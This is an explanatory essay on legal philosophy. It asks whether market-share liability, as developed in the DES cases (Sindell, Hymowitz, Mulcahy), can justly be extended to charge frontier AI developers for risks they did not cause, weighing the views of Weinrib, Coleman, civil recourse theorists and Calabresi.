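# Corrective-justice objections to making AI developers pay for risks they did not cause

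## What would it mean to charge AI developers by share of risk?

Market-share liability is a rule of American tort law under which each maker of a harmful product pays a fraction of a victim's loss equal to its share of the market when nobody can prove whose product hurt her. It originated in 1980 in a lawsuit over DES, a drug that doctors gave to pregnant women. Legal scholars have since proposed related charges for companies that build the most powerful AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Under such charges, a developer might have to pay for damage that a competitor's model caused, or for a disaster that may never happen.

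Some legal philosophers object to courts ordering payments of this kind. They argue that damages exist to make a wrongdoer repair the injury it did to a particular person, and that a firm that pays without having injured that person is in effect paying a tax that judges invented. The dispute is about only one element of a tort claim, causation.

### What a plaintiff has to prove

Tort law lets a person who has suffered a wrongful injury sue whoever inflicted it. She brings the case herself, and any damages go to her and not to the state, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* explains. In negligence, the tort that produces the most litigation, she must show that each of four elements is more probable than not: the defendant owed her a duty of care, it breached that duty by taking less care than a reasonable person would, the breach caused her injury,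 and she suffered a loss that the law recognises.

Courts have only begun to decide how duty and breach apply to AI developers. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out that, as a general principle, a company owes reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably endanger. Under strict liability, which covers activities such as storing explosives in a populated area, a plaintiff doesn't have to prove breach. The defendant is liable however careful it was, but only for harm it caused.

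Factual causation means that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's wrongful act. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan 2026) stresses that the wrongful part of the conduct must make the difference. Suppose a developer carelessly skips a safety test and its model later injures someone. If the test would have found nothing, the injury would have happened anyway, and a claim based on skipping the test fails.

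Market-share liability relaxes only this element. Suppose ten firms of equal size sold the same dangerous product, and one unit injured the plaintiff. Even if all ten were careless and her injury is beyond doubt, she would ordinarily lose against each firm, because there is a 90% chance that another firm made the unit.

### The DES cases

Something close to this happened to the daughters of women who took diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic estrogen. *Write This Down* (Page 2019) traces the history. A British scientist created the drug in 1938, and in 1947 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved marketing it to prevent miscarriages. As many as six million women took it and gave birth to as many as three million daughters, though other estimates are much lower. Hundreds of companies made DES with the same chemical formula. In 1971 the physician Arthur Herbst published the first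 scientific report linking the drug to a cancer, clear-cell adenocarcinoma, in the daughters. The FDA advised against its use in pregnancy the same year.

Judith Sindell was one of those daughters. Surgeons had removed a malignant tumour from her bladder, and doctors had to monitor her constantly for more. She sued eleven drug companies for $1 million in compensation, and her case reached the Supreme Court of California as *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). About 200 firms had made the drug, and she could not say which one had made her mother's pills. The cancer takes at least 10 or 12 years to appear, and by then patients, doctors and pharmacies may have no record of the brand. The manufacturers did not know either, because they sold to wholesalers and did not track who took the drug. The trial court dismissed her claims because she could not identify the manufacturer.

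On appeal her lawyers relied chiefly on *Summers v. Tice* (1948), a case about a hunting accident. In November 1945 Charles Summers was hunting quail with two companions. A bird rose between them, and both companions fired in his direction from 75 yards away. One pellet hit Summers in the eye and another hit his lip. The eye wound accounted for most of the damages, and that pellet came from one gun, but nobody could tell which. Each man was 50 percent likely to have fired it, which falls just short of "more probable than not". The Supreme Court of California therefore shifted the burden of proof to the two shooters. Because both had been careless toward Summers, it was up to them "each to absolve himself if he can", and each was liable for the whole loss. Lawyers call this rule alternative liability, and nearly all American courts accept it.

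Three decades later, the Supreme Court of California declined to apply the hunters' rule unmodified to DES. Summers had sued both men who could have shot him, but Sindell's appeal involved only five of about 200 companies, and quite possibly none of the five had made the pills. The majority also rejected her argument that the companies had acted in concert, because copying one another's testing and marketing is ordinary business practice.

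The majority instead counted sales rather than firms. If all 200 firms are counted equally, each is very unlikely to be the culprit, but by Sindell's account Eli Lilly and five or six other companies had sold 90% of the DES on the market. The court held that once a plaintiff sues the makers of a "substantial" share of the drug, the burden of proof shifts to those companies, and each pays a share of the judgment equal to its market share. A firm with 10% of the market pays $100,000 of a $1 million loss.

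A company can still avoid liability by proving that it could not have made the pills in question, which is called exculpation. One defendant had already left the case by showing that it made no DES until after Sindell was born. Liability is also several, meaning that each firm owes only its own share, as Geistfeld (2006) notes in *The Doctrinal Unity of Alternative Liability and Market-Share Liability*, citing a later decision of the same court. If another firm has gone out of business, the victim does not recover that firm's share.

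The judges defended the arithmetic across many cases, not within each one. If ten women each lost $1 million and records were perfect, a firm with 10% of the market would on average be found to have injured one of them, and would owe her the full $1 million. Under the market-share rule, it owes each of the ten $100,000, which adds up to the same amount. The firm's total bill is about right if the sales figures are, though the majority admitted that some error was inevitable. But on average, nine-tenths of the firm's money goes to women whom other companies injured.

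That last fact has divided courts ever since. By 2005, according to a survey that Geistfeld cites, at most twenty American jurisdictions had decided whether to accept market-share liability, and nine of them had rejected it. New York's highest court went further than California's by holding makers liable even where the plaintiff clearly could not have taken their drug. The three dissenters in California wanted the legislature to handle the problem.

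### Two kinds of justice

Philosophers describe the disagreement using a distinction that goes back to Aristotle. Under corrective justice, a person who wrongfully injures another owes that person repair. The principle concerns only those two people. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice*, Bill steals Alice's computer and must return or replace it, even if the very rich Charles could more easily spare one.

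Distributive justice governs how a whole group shares benefits and burdens. It needs a criterion for the shares, such as need, desert or equality, and someone to apply it, such as a legislature designing a tax system.

Market-share liability has features of both corrective and distributive justice. Sindell said that a drug maker had wronged her, and she asked for damages for her own injury, which is a matter of corrective justice. But a formula applied across an industry determines how much each company pays, and the company pays it to a woman it probably never harmed.

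### Why anyone would want this for AI

Victims of AI systems may face a worse form of the DES daughters' problem. van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a criminal who uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login. The victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone whose system it was. Tracing is hardest with open models, whose weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) anyone can download and run in private. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can log what users do with it. Ramakrishnan concludes that the need to prove causation gives a developer some reason to release a model openly, even though that is riskier, because victims will find it harder to trace the harm back. The risk that a jury will call the release negligent gives the developer a reason not to.

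A different problem arises when the system that did the damage is known but several companies were involved. One may have supplied the training data, a second trained the base model, a third adapted it and a fourth deployed it. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) describes how hard it then becomes to prove each company's part. All four contributed to the same output, whereas only one firm made the pills that Sindell's mother took.

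Even when liability can be proved, a developer may be unable to pay the full damages it owes. Lawyers call such a defendant judgment-proof. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites estimates of $125 billion for the damage from Hurricane Katrina and $16 trillion for the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States. No AI company is likely to be able to pay the larger amount alone. Traditional insurance would not fill the gap either. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026) starts from the premise that traditional policies cannot handle the extreme risks of frontier AI.

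The victims of such a catastrophe would go largely uncompensated. The shortfall also weakens a company's reasons to be careful beforehand, as a hypothetical from Ramakrishnan illustrates. A developer with $5 billion in assets might cause a $200 billion catastrophe. It can spend $50 million on safety and face a 0.5% risk, or spend $200 million and face a 0.1% risk. The extra $150 million lowers the expected harm to the public by $800 million, so the precaution is worth the money. But the developer can never lose more than its $5 billion. If it must pay for any harm regardless of care, the precaution lowers its own expected loss by only $20 million, and a firm that considered only its own finances would not take it. Ramakrishnan thinks that ordinary negligence law does better, since a firm that takes the precaution improves its chance of owing nothing.

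Damages do not work at all for the most extreme disasters. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* points out that no one would be left to sue over human extinction, and no one could sue if a disaster had put the courts out of action. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, writes in a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI that ordinary damages cannot make a company bear the cost of catastrophes too large to compensate. Any charge meant to change how developers act on such risks has to be imposed before the catastrophe happens.

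### Four situations

Sales were a fair measure of risk for DES because every maker used the same chemical formula. AI models differ in what they can do and in how well their developers guard them, so a company with few customers might create much of the danger. Proposals for AI therefore tend to replace market share with an estimate of risk. Friedman suggests a formula that includes computing power, model size and revenue from AI products. What a developer would pay for under such a formula depends on what has happened and what anyone can prove, so four situations need separate treatment.

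In Situation A, unidentified models cause many separate harms. For example, thousands of people lose their savings to fraud, and investigators establish that the criminals used downloaded AI models but cannot match any theft to a particular model. This is the closest parallel to DES because there are many victims and several possible sources, and over many cases each developer's payments could come to approximate the harm its own model did.

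Situation B involves a single catastrophe, again caused by a model that nobody can identify. An AI model writes a computer worm that does $100 billion of damage, and five developers have carelessly released models capable of writing it. If the five bear equal shares, each pays $20 billion. The developer whose model wrote the worm then pays $80 billion less than the harm it caused, and the other four each pay $20 billion for harm they did not cause. Because there is no series of similar cases, these differences will not average out over time.

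Situation C is also a single catastrophe, but everyone knows whose model was responsible, and that developer can't afford to pay for all the harm. It pays until it has nothing left, and its rivals pay the rest in proportion to how risky each of them is. Friedman calls this arrangement shared residual liability. Unlike the DES makers, any of whom could have made the pills that injured Sindell, the rivals in situation C certainly did not cause the disaster.

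In Situation D, no catastrophe has happened yet. The developer owes a risk charge, a payment set by the danger it creates and due whether or not harm follows. Weil's own proposal, which he summarises in a post for LawAI, is a partial version of this. Courts would add punitive damages to compensation when a smaller accident came close to being an uncontainable one. Unlike a pure risk charge, this still requires an accident and a plaintiff. With a pure charge, nobody has yet suffered the loss, so there is no victim to whom a court could award the money.

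## Why do some philosophers say damages must link one wrongdoer to one victim?

In each of the four situations, a developer could owe money to people it had not injured, or owe it before anyone was harmed. Ernest Weinrib, a legal philosopher at the University of Toronto, holds that no court can justify such a payment as damages. He developed the argument in articles in the 1980s and in the book *The Idea of Private Law* (1995). A court that awards damages takes money from one person and gives it to another, so Weinrib thinks the court needs a single reason that justifies both the taking and the giving.

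### Weinrib's argument

Weinrib's *Understanding Tort Law* (1989) sets out the argument at length, and his talk *The Special Morality of Tort Law* (1989) gives a shorter version. The steps below draw on both.

1. Two features make a lawsuit a tort suit. The victim collects from the person she sues, and that person owes her nothing unless he caused her injury. If he paid the state instead, we would call the payment a fine. If she collected from a central fund, we would call it a compensation scheme.
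2. An award of damages is one transfer. The defendant loses exactly what the plaintiff gains, and her loss fixes the sum.
3. A reason for the award must therefore apply to both of them. A reason that applies only to him cannot show why she should get the money, and a reason that applies only to her cannot show why he should supply it.
4. The usual reasons apply to one party each. Deterrence is a reason to charge careless people, including the lucky ones who hurt nobody, whoever receives the money. Compensation is a reason to help injured people, including those whom nobody wronged, whoever pays.
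5. Adding the two reasons together does not help. Deterrence would then stop at careless people who happen to hurt someone, and compensation would stop at victims who can find a careless injurer. Neither reason explains why it should stop there.
6. The wrong itself does apply to both parties. He did it and she suffered it. His duty not to injure her and her right that he not injure her are two descriptions of one relationship.
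7. So a court can justify damages only between the person who did a wrong and the person who suffered that same wrong.

Some philosophers hold that a single injustice explains both why the defendant must pay and why the plaintiff must be paid, a thesis called correlativity. The injustice must be a completed wrong, meaning a wrongful act that has injured someone. *Causation and Wrongdoing* (Weinrib 1987) puts this in a sentence modelled on Kant: "wrongfulness without causation is empty; causation without wrongfulness is blind." A driver who speeds home without hitting anyone has no victim to repay, and a person hurt by a careful driver has suffered a misfortune but has not been wronged.

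A sceptic might question step 3 because the reason for taking money can differ from the reason for spending it. A city can fine speeding drivers to slow them down and spend the money on potholes, and nobody objects. But the fines do not have to equal the repair bill. In tort law, what the wrongdoer pays equals what the victim receives in every case, and Weinrib thinks it would be an extraordinary coincidence if two unrelated aims kept producing the same figure.

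Richard Posner, a judge and a founder of the economic analysis of law, argued that tort law has a single aim, to prevent accidents that cost more than their prevention. On his account, damages give the defendant a motive to take care and the plaintiff a motive to sue. Apart from giving her that motive, paying the money to the plaintiff is "from the economic standpoint a detail", as Weinrib quotes him.

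Weinrib gives an example in which a defendant can spend $100 to remove a 25% chance of a $1,000 injury. The expected loss is $250, so he ought to spend the $100. The threat of damages a little over $400 is enough to persuade him, because a 25% chance of paying $400 has an expected cost of $100. The plaintiff must also expect some compensation, or she may spend $200 protecting herself when he could have prevented the injury for $100. Weinrib says that an award of $800 would be enough to stop her. By his own method, anything over $200 would do, because a 25% chance of an uncovered loss below $800 has an expected cost of less than $200. This error does not affect his point that deterrence requires one minimum sum from the defendant and a different minimum for the plaintiff, and that neither is the $1,000 a court would award.

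Economists have a good explanation for why damages equal the victim's loss. A court seldom knows what a precaution would have cost, but with this rule it doesn't need to. A defendant who must pay for the whole $250 injury will take every precaution that costs less than $250 and none that costs more. But this doesn't explain why the victim gets the money, because the defendant would be just as careful if it went to the government. Nor does it explain why only the victim may sue. If the law's only purpose were to enforce good behaviour, it could offer a reward to anyone who sued.

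The Supreme Court of California defended market-share liability on the ground that, over many cases, each company's total payments would roughly match the harm it caused. Weinrib's argument leads him to reject this defense. He considers each pairing of injurer and victim separately, so a correct total across many cases cannot justify making a particular defendant pay a particular plaintiff.

Weinrib also found the California rule inconsistent. In the earlier example, the firm with 10% of the market owes ten women $100,000 each. But the court let firms avoid liability in any case where they could prove that they had not made the pills. If the firm proves this in three of the cases, it pays only $700,000, which is less than its proper share. A court that really believed liability should average out to market share would ignore the proof, as New York's highest court later did. Weinrib compared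 causation in *Sindell* to the feeling in an amputated limb, because the judges had removed the requirement but still sensed it. In a later article, *Causal Uncertainty*, he returned to cases where nobody can tell which defendant caused the injury.

### Coleman's change of mind

Jules Coleman, a philosopher who taught at Yale Law School, at first denied almost everything in step 7. In *Property, Wrongfulness and the Duty to Compensate*, Coleman (1987) separated three questions that a tort suit combines: whether the plaintiff has suffered a loss that someone ought to make good, whether the defendant has done something that justifies making him pay, and what arrangement should be used to make good the loss. On his early view, corrective justice bears on the first two questions but does not settle the third.

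The separation came from looking at what a careless person gains. A driver who skimps on his brakes saves the cost of new ones, whether he gets home safely or runs someone over. His wrongful gain and his victim's wrongful loss are therefore different sums with different origins, and a government could cancel each separately. Perry calls this the "annulment" theory in *The Moral Foundations of Tort Law*. Coleman agreed that injurers should often pay their victims, but he thought the reason was usefulness, chiefly deterrence, not justice.

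On that view, a state could take from careless drug makers the money their carelessness had saved them, pay the DES daughters from a fund, and no injustice would remain. Market-share liability would be a rough version of this. Others went further and proposed pooling payments from everyone who creates a risk.

Weinrib objected that no loss is "wrongful" by itself, because calling it wrongful already refers to the person who wrongfully inflicted it. He also tried to show that the defendant's gain matches the victim's loss, arguing that once the injury happens, the gain becomes the sum that would undo it. Sherwin, in *Why Is Corrective Justice Just?*, dismisses this as "alchemy", and with reason. If a man saves $200 on brakes and then hits a surgeon, who loses $1 million as a result, his gain is still $200.

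Coleman eventually gave up the annulment theory, though mainly for a different reason. Gardner, in *Corrective Justice, Corrected*, notes that Coleman last defended it in a 1992 article based on a 1988 lecture. Coleman's book *Risks and Wrongs*, which abandoned the theory, also came out in 1992. Simons, in *Jules Coleman and Corrective Justice in Tort Law*, explains that the annulment theory requires a world without wrongful losses but gives the injurer no special reason to bring it about. The government or a rich neighbour has just as much reason to act. Corrective justice then starts to look like distributive justice, which also concerns who ends up with what. Most people think that if I break your window, I have a reason to fix it that a passer-by lacks, and the annulment theory does not account for that reason.

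Under Coleman's later theory, set out in *The Practice of Corrective Justice*, people who are responsible for the wrongful losses of others have a duty to repair them. Postema, in *Risks, Wrongs, and Responsibility*, illustrates the limits of that duty with a pizza parlour. If a competitor puts it out of business by making better pizza, the owner's loss is not wrongful. If the competitor does so by spreading lies about a dirty kitchen, the loss is wrongful, and the liar owes the owner the amount of that loss, whether he was wicked or merely thoughtless. He owes nothing for losses that other people caused.

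On this view, a DES maker whose pills went to other women is not responsible for Judith Sindell's cancer, so it has no duty of corrective justice to repair her loss. The later Coleman agrees with Weinrib up to this point.

Coleman and Weinrib disagree about cases where nobody can establish who is responsible to whom. Coleman thinks corrective justice gives no answer in these cases, so a society has to look for one elsewhere. Postema lists the options: leave the loss with the victim, charge whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, charge a pool of people who were at fault, or spread it across the community. Coleman puts much of product liability in this part of tort law, which he thinks serves markets instead of corrective justice, and he does not regard such rules as mistakes. Keren-Paz (2012), in *Risks and Wrongs' Account of Corrective Justice in Tort Law*, finds a stricter test in one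 passage of Coleman's work. Under that test, a court would itself impose a wrongful loss if it charged a defendant who was neither responsible for the harm, nor able to avoid it cheaply, nor well placed to spread the cost. A careless drug company could plausibly avoid harm and spread costs, so Coleman can accept the result in *Sindell* while denying that it does corrective justice. Weinrib cannot accept it as tort law at all. Coleman thinks that whether judges should be the ones to adopt such a rule depends on a theory of what courts do well, but Keren-Paz points out that he does not offer one.

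### The power to sue

John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky, two American law professors, think that theories of repair misdescribe what happens after an injury. If the victim never sues, the wrongdoer pays nothing and no official pursues him. On their account, the law gives the victim the power to have the state hold the person who wronged her accountable, if she chooses. They call this civil recourse, and they argue that a state owes its citizens some such power because it forbids them to take revenge. The theory easily explains awards that do not repair a loss, such as token damages for a wrong that caused no loss and punitive damages that exceed the victim's loss.

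It also produces a different objection to market-share liability. Weinrib looks for one reason that explains both why the company should pay and why Sindell should receive the money, and the later Coleman asks whether this company has a duty to repair this loss. A civil recourse theorist asks whether Sindell may call on the state to act against this company. She may only if the company wronged her, and it didn't if its pills went to other women, even if it tested the drug as carelessly as the firm that did wrong her. She has no power to sue for the women it did injure, so it doesn't help that the company's total liability would match the harm it caused. The same objection would apply if the company owed her one dollar.

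Yet the theory also gives her an argument. A DES maker did wrong her, and if no court will hear her because the records are gone, the state has forbidden her to retaliate and given her nothing in exchange. Someone who holds this view could reasonably require less proof of which firm injured her. Making a firm pay when everyone knows it did not injure her would be much harder to justify.

### Is the link necessary?

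Guido Calabresi, a Yale law professor, denied that accident law logically has to pair one injurer with one victim. He wanted it to reduce the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. A government could do that by charging dangerous activities through one institution and paying injured people through another. As Weinrib explains, Calabresi therefore distinguished acts that raise the risk of some kind of injury from acts that cause a particular injury. To prevent future accidents, we mainly need to know which acts raise the risk.

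The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Tort Law* describes how an economist would assign damages. A court cannot undo the cost of a past accident, so it can only decide who bears it. The economist thinks it should be whoever can prevent similar accidents most cheaply. That is often the injurer, but on this view having caused the harm is only evidence that he is the right person to charge. If someone else could prevent such accidents more cheaply, the economist no longer has a reason to charge the injurer.

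Calabresi also took the courts' willingness to relax the proof of causation as a sign that tort law could do without causation. Weinrib replies that a court can shift the burden of proving causation without deciding that causation is unimportant, and that judges would not agonise over that burden if causation did not matter. This is a good answer for *Summers v. Tice*, where either hunter could still clear himself, but a poor one for New York, where a DES maker could not clear itself.

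Court practice gives each side less support than it might hope for. Robertson (2009) records that Calabresi himself acknowledged the "virtual universality" of the ordinary test of factual causation. In *The Challenge to the Individual Causation Requirement in Mass Products Torts*, Gifford (2005) found that the individual causation requirement seemed to have prevailed by the end of the 1980s in suits over mass-marketed products, even though economic ideas had reshaped much of the surrounding law. But Gifford attributes the judges' caution more to worries about the proper limits of their office than to belief in corrective justice.

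Calabresi is right on the narrow question of logic, and Weinrib does not disagree. Weinrib accepts that a central fund might deal with accidents better. But he argues that a fund would replace tort law, and that a judge who orders damages while reasoning like the manager of one is doing neither job properly.

Coleman's later theory contains a concession that seems to weaken the link between wrongdoer and victim. He compares the duty to repair to a debt, which no longer exists once anyone has paid it. New Zealand has replaced most accident lawsuits with a public compensation scheme. According to Simons, Coleman suggested at a 1992 conference that people there would have no rights of corrective justice if the scheme paid them adequately. Sherwin concludes that the theory rests entirely on the plaintiff's claim to be paid, and that the defendant's duty is secondary. If so, Coleman has moved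 back towards the theory he gave up.

The comparison with debt helps Coleman more than Sherwin allows. If my brother pays my rent, the rent was still mine to pay until he did, and my landlord could not have sent him the bill. Sherwin notes that in some circumstances a third party who pays a debt takes over the creditor's rights, and so can recover the money from the debtor. The comparison supports letting a state pay on behalf of wrongdoers, but not letting a plaintiff demand payment from someone of her choosing who had no part in her injury. Coleman still has to explain why the victim loses her claim. He mentions consent and forfeiture, but neither fits a New Zealander born after parliament abolished most injury lawsuits.

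Sherwin grants that Weinrib has described tort law correctly but asks why anyone should care. She imagines an office building whose owner neglects the lift until it crashes and injures several people. We could fine owners to make them inspect their lifts. We may pity the injured, but we leave many other undeserved losses uncompensated. Sherwin asks what further reason there is to make this owner pay these people. She says Weinrib shows that the practice is coherent, but not why it should govern us. Her own practical reason is that people accept the law more readily when they see crash victims recover damages than when an official tells them that lifts have become safer.

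Weinrib concedes that identifying the features of tort law does not make them desirable, and that whether to keep it depends on the alternatives. But he also argues that a judge has to settle what the two parties owe each other and has no authority to impose a policy of her own choosing on them. His other argument draws on an idea of equality from Aristotle and Kant, that neither party may set the terms of their dealings alone. A clumsy driver must therefore meet the same standard as everyone else, because otherwise how much danger the other party has to put up with would depend on his clumsiness.

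Coleman had already objected that equality settles very little, since a rule that nobody ever pays for injuries also treats everyone alike. Weinrib answers that the equality must hold between the two people in each case, and a rule against all recovery would let every injurer put himself ahead of his victim. This answer rules out some laws, but it does not obviously show that a victim who cannot identify her injurer should go without compensation.

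Alexander (1992), in *Foreword*, gives the clearest account of what corrective justice might add to other kinds of justice, though he doubts it adds much. He thinks it covers only people who do wrong intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, which leaves it "a small room, and quite possibly just a closet". If he is right, corrective justice does not cover ordinary carelessness, and courts already distribute losses every time they decide a negligence case. Market-share liability would then depart less from what courts already do than Weinrib supposes.

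Suppose three people, A, B and C, have ten units of wealth each, and A deliberately destroys nine of B's. If A deserves a penalty of two units and the three should otherwise share what is left equally, A ends up with 5⅔ units and B and C with 7⅔ each. C loses 2⅓ units despite having done nothing. Under corrective justice, A bears the whole loss and is left with one unit, while B and C have ten each.

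Many people will find the second outcome fairer because of C. But the DES makers only partly fit the example. A company whose pills went to other women did not injure Sindell, just as C did not injure B. Unlike C, though, that company had been, by Sindell's account, as careless as the one that injured her.

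## Is market-share liability a tax, and would that make it unjust?

When C gives up 2⅓ units to help cover a loss that A caused, C is in effect paying a tax. Critics say the same of a DES maker that pays Judith Sindell although its pills went to other women. The company pays because it sold the drug, the amount depends on how much it sold, and most of the money goes to people it did not injure. The critics think it is unjust for a judge to impose such a tax and call it damages.

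Weinrib (2025), in *Incertidumbre causal*, the Spanish translation of *Causal Uncertainty*, bases the objection on geography. DES on sale in New York posed no danger to women who bought their pills in California, so a company that sold only in New York was careless, but not toward them. But every company that supplied DES to the pharmacy a plaintiff's mother used did endanger the plaintiff. If she can show which pharmacy that was, Weinrib would let her recover her whole loss from any of those companies, as the wounded hunter could in *Summers v. Tice*.

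Courts that accept market-share liability treat a single pharmacy as the smallest market in which to calculate shares. When there is less evidence, they may use a county, a state or the whole country. A company might then owe a large part of one woman's loss and a tiny part of another's, depending on which records survived. Weinrib thinks that courts treat the companies evenly only if they use a national market. But using a national market also removes any connection between a company and a particular woman, so he concludes that judges who use one are doing distributive justice.

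### *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly*

In 1989 New York's highest court decided to use the national market to apportion liability, in a case named after Mindy Hymowitz, a nurse. She had begun calling lawyers from her hospital bed in 1979, aged 24, after a hysterectomy. Page quotes her later recollection that "somebody had to be held responsible".

She could not identify the manufacturer, as New York law then required. The time limit for suing also ran from the date of exposure to a harmful substance, so it had expired for many DES daughters before they knew they were ill. In 1986 the state legislature changed the time limit and gave people one year to bring expired claims involving DES or any of four other substances, but it did not address the problem of identifying the manufacturer.

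In *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly & Co* (1989), the New York Court of Appeals decided four DES suits together, knowing that nearly 500 similar ones were pending in the state. Chief Judge Wachtler, writing for four of the five judges, could draw on other states' experience. In California, lawyers had argued for years about market shares in smaller areas before settling on national figures. Wisconsin's supreme court had adopted risk-contribution liability, under which a jury decides in each case how much risk each company created for the plaintiff. Wachtler considered this the most refined approach, but he didn't want juries to repeat the exercise for scores of companies in hundreds of cases. He chose the national market for what he called "essentially practical reasons".

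He admitted that the choice had a price. Suppose that two companies each made half of the country's DES, and that one sold only in New York and the other only in Iowa. Women in New York lose $10 million, all of it because of the first company's pills. If a New York court uses national shares, each company owes these women $5 million, and the Iowa company is paying entirely for injuries it did not cause. (In practice the Iowa company might object that a New York court has no power over it. McGuire (1991), in *Market-Share Liability After Hymowitz and Conley*, argues that limits on jurisdiction should restrain the broadest versions of the rule.)

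Wachtler therefore said that each company should pay according to its "over-all culpability", measured by the risk it had created for the public at large. He could not say that the payments would match the harm each company did in New York, or the risk it posed to a particular plaintiff. The two companies in the example owe the same under his measure, because they sold equal quantities of the same dangerous drug.

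If culpability toward the public is the reason for paying, it doesn't matter whether a company can prove that a plaintiff's mother never took its pills. Two defendants, Upjohn and Rexall, had good evidence of this. Upjohn sold its DES for pregnancy as a soft capsule with a liquid centre, but one plaintiff's mother remembered a round white tablet and another's remembered a hard, dark red pill. Rexall sold its DES only through Rexall drugstores, and both families had bought theirs elsewhere. The majority kept both companies in the case anyway. Wachtler thought it would be a windfall for a company to escape liability because its pill was easy to recognise or because it sold only to certain shops. A company could avoid liability only by showing that it had not sold DES for use in pregnancy.

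Judge Mollen, who dissented in part, accepted the national market but would have dismissed the claims against Upjohn and Rexall. He pointed out that every other court to adopt a form of collective liability for DES had let companies clear themselves, and he accused the majority of "judicial legislating". He said the legislature could have written such a rule in 1986 if it had wanted one. He also wanted the plaintiffs to recover in full, so he would have made each remaining company liable for the whole loss, with a right to claim contributions from the others.

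Wachtler answered that this would make liability a matter of luck. A large company with a memorable pill would repeatedly escape liability, while a small one with plain white tablets could owe the full damages. If a woman lost $1 million, a company with 1% of the market would owe her $10,000 under the majority's rule and up to $1 million under Mollen's. Mollen's rule ties liability to causation only for companies that happen to have proof that they did not cause the loss. Each of the others would face liability for an entire loss that it very probably did not cause.

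The US Supreme Court declined to hear the companies' appeal. The New York decision has had little influence beyond DES, which Wachtler had called "a singular case". Bexis (2010), a blogger hostile to market-share liability, reports that New York courts have refused to apply it to guns, lead paint pigment and breast implants. Goldberg and Zipursky (1999), in *Concern for Cause*, doubt that the judges would have gone so far if the legislature had not first revived the DES claims.

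### Iowa's refusal

Three years before *Hymowitz*, the Supreme Court of Iowa had rejected market-share liability in *Mulcahy v. Eli Lilly & Co* (1986). Linda Mulcahy's mother took DES in Ames in 1949 and could not remember where she had bought it. Mulcahy sued 25 companies, although she had evidence that at most three of them had sold the drug in Ames. The court held that she had to prove which company had made or supplied her mother's pills.

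The justices described the market-share cases as providing "a kind of court-constructed insurance plan". They called making companies pay without proof that those companies had caused the injury "social engineering", and thought a legislature should decide whether to do it. The legislature would have to settle whether the industry should bear these losses at all, by what principles and procedures, and how much each company should pay. The justices noted that courts in other states had given widely different answers to the last question.

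The comparison with insurance is only partly right. An insurer agrees to cover losses in return for a premium, but nobody had paid Upjohn to insure other drug companies' customers. A tax that funds a public insurance scheme would be a closer comparison. The Iowa justices, without calling such a scheme unjust, said that it "may or may not be a desirable result" and that it was not for them to create it.

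### How much like a tax is it?

Five features help distinguish a tax from damages. The table applies them to ordinary damages, the California and New York versions of market-share liability, and a simple annual levy that a legislature might impose on AI developers.

| | Ordinary damages | *Sindell* (California) | *Hymowitz* (New York) | Annual levy on AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must the payer have done wrong? | Yes, except under strict liability | Yes, except under strict liability | Yes, except under strict liability | No |
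| What fixes the amount? | The victim's loss | The victim's loss and the company's market share | The victim's loss and the company's national market share | A formula in the statute, such as a percentage of revenue |
| Can a company escape by proving it did not injure the victim? | Yes, and the victim normally has to prove that it did | Yes | No, only by proving that it did not sell DES for pregnancy | No |
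| Who receives the money? | The victim | The victim | The victim | The government or a public fund |
| Who decided on the charge? | Mostly judges | Judges | Judges | The legislature |

The clearest difference between market-share liability and a tax is wrongdoing. People pay fuel tax for driving lawfully, but in California, as McGuire explains, a plaintiff still has to show that the companies were negligent or strictly liable for their product. In *Hymowitz*, the New York judges based the whole charge on the companies' culpability in selling DES, so in this respect even that charge is closer to a fine than to a tax.

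Market-share liability resembles a sales tax in that each company's share depends on its sales, but the total to be shared depends on the injuries. If DES had harmed nobody, no company would have owed anything, however many pills it had sold, whereas a sales tax would still have been due.

The money also goes only to women who can prove that DES injured them. Gifford (2006), in *The Death of Causation*, points out that any compensation scheme needs one rule for raising money and another for paying it out. In ordinary tort law, the requirement that the defendant wrongfully caused the injury serves as both. Legislatures that set up workers' compensation, which pays employees for injuries at work without proof of fault, had to write new versions of both rules. Judges who adopted market-share liability changed the rule for who pays but largely kept the one for who receives the money. Gifford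 thinks courts have mostly failed to find coherent replacements, probably because the task is beyond them.

Judges created market-share liability, but that doesn't make it a tax, because they also created most of negligence law. Whether they have the authority to create this charge is a separate question.

*Sindell* resembles a tax mainly because it divides damages according to sales. *Hymowitz* resembles one more closely because a company cannot avoid liability by proving that it did not injure the plaintiff. But in both cases wrongdoers pay and the money goes to the people injured, so "a fine that the court gives to victims" would be more accurate than "a tax". Weinrib's objection would still apply, because a fine paid to a stranger lacks the link between wrongdoer and victim that he thinks damages need.

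### Suppose that it is a tax

A defender of market-share liability can accept that it is a tax and question whether that makes it unjust. Governments tax people who have done no harm in order to help strangers, and few philosophers think that all such taxes are unjust. The defender still has to justify making AI developers in particular pay this one.

The simplest defense of market-share liability is that every DES maker made money from selling a dangerous drug, and the more it sold, the more it earned. If those who profit from a risk should help pay for the resulting harm, market share is a reasonable measure of what each owes.

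But some doctors prescribed DES for morning sickness, and any patient it relieved benefited from the drug, as the companies did. The argument that beneficiaries should pay has more trouble with AI, because much of the benefit may go to people other than the developer. If a model helps medical researchers find a cure, patients gain far more than the developer earns, so the argument would require charging the patients as well. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, gives these wider benefits as a reason to keep developers' insurance premiums affordable.

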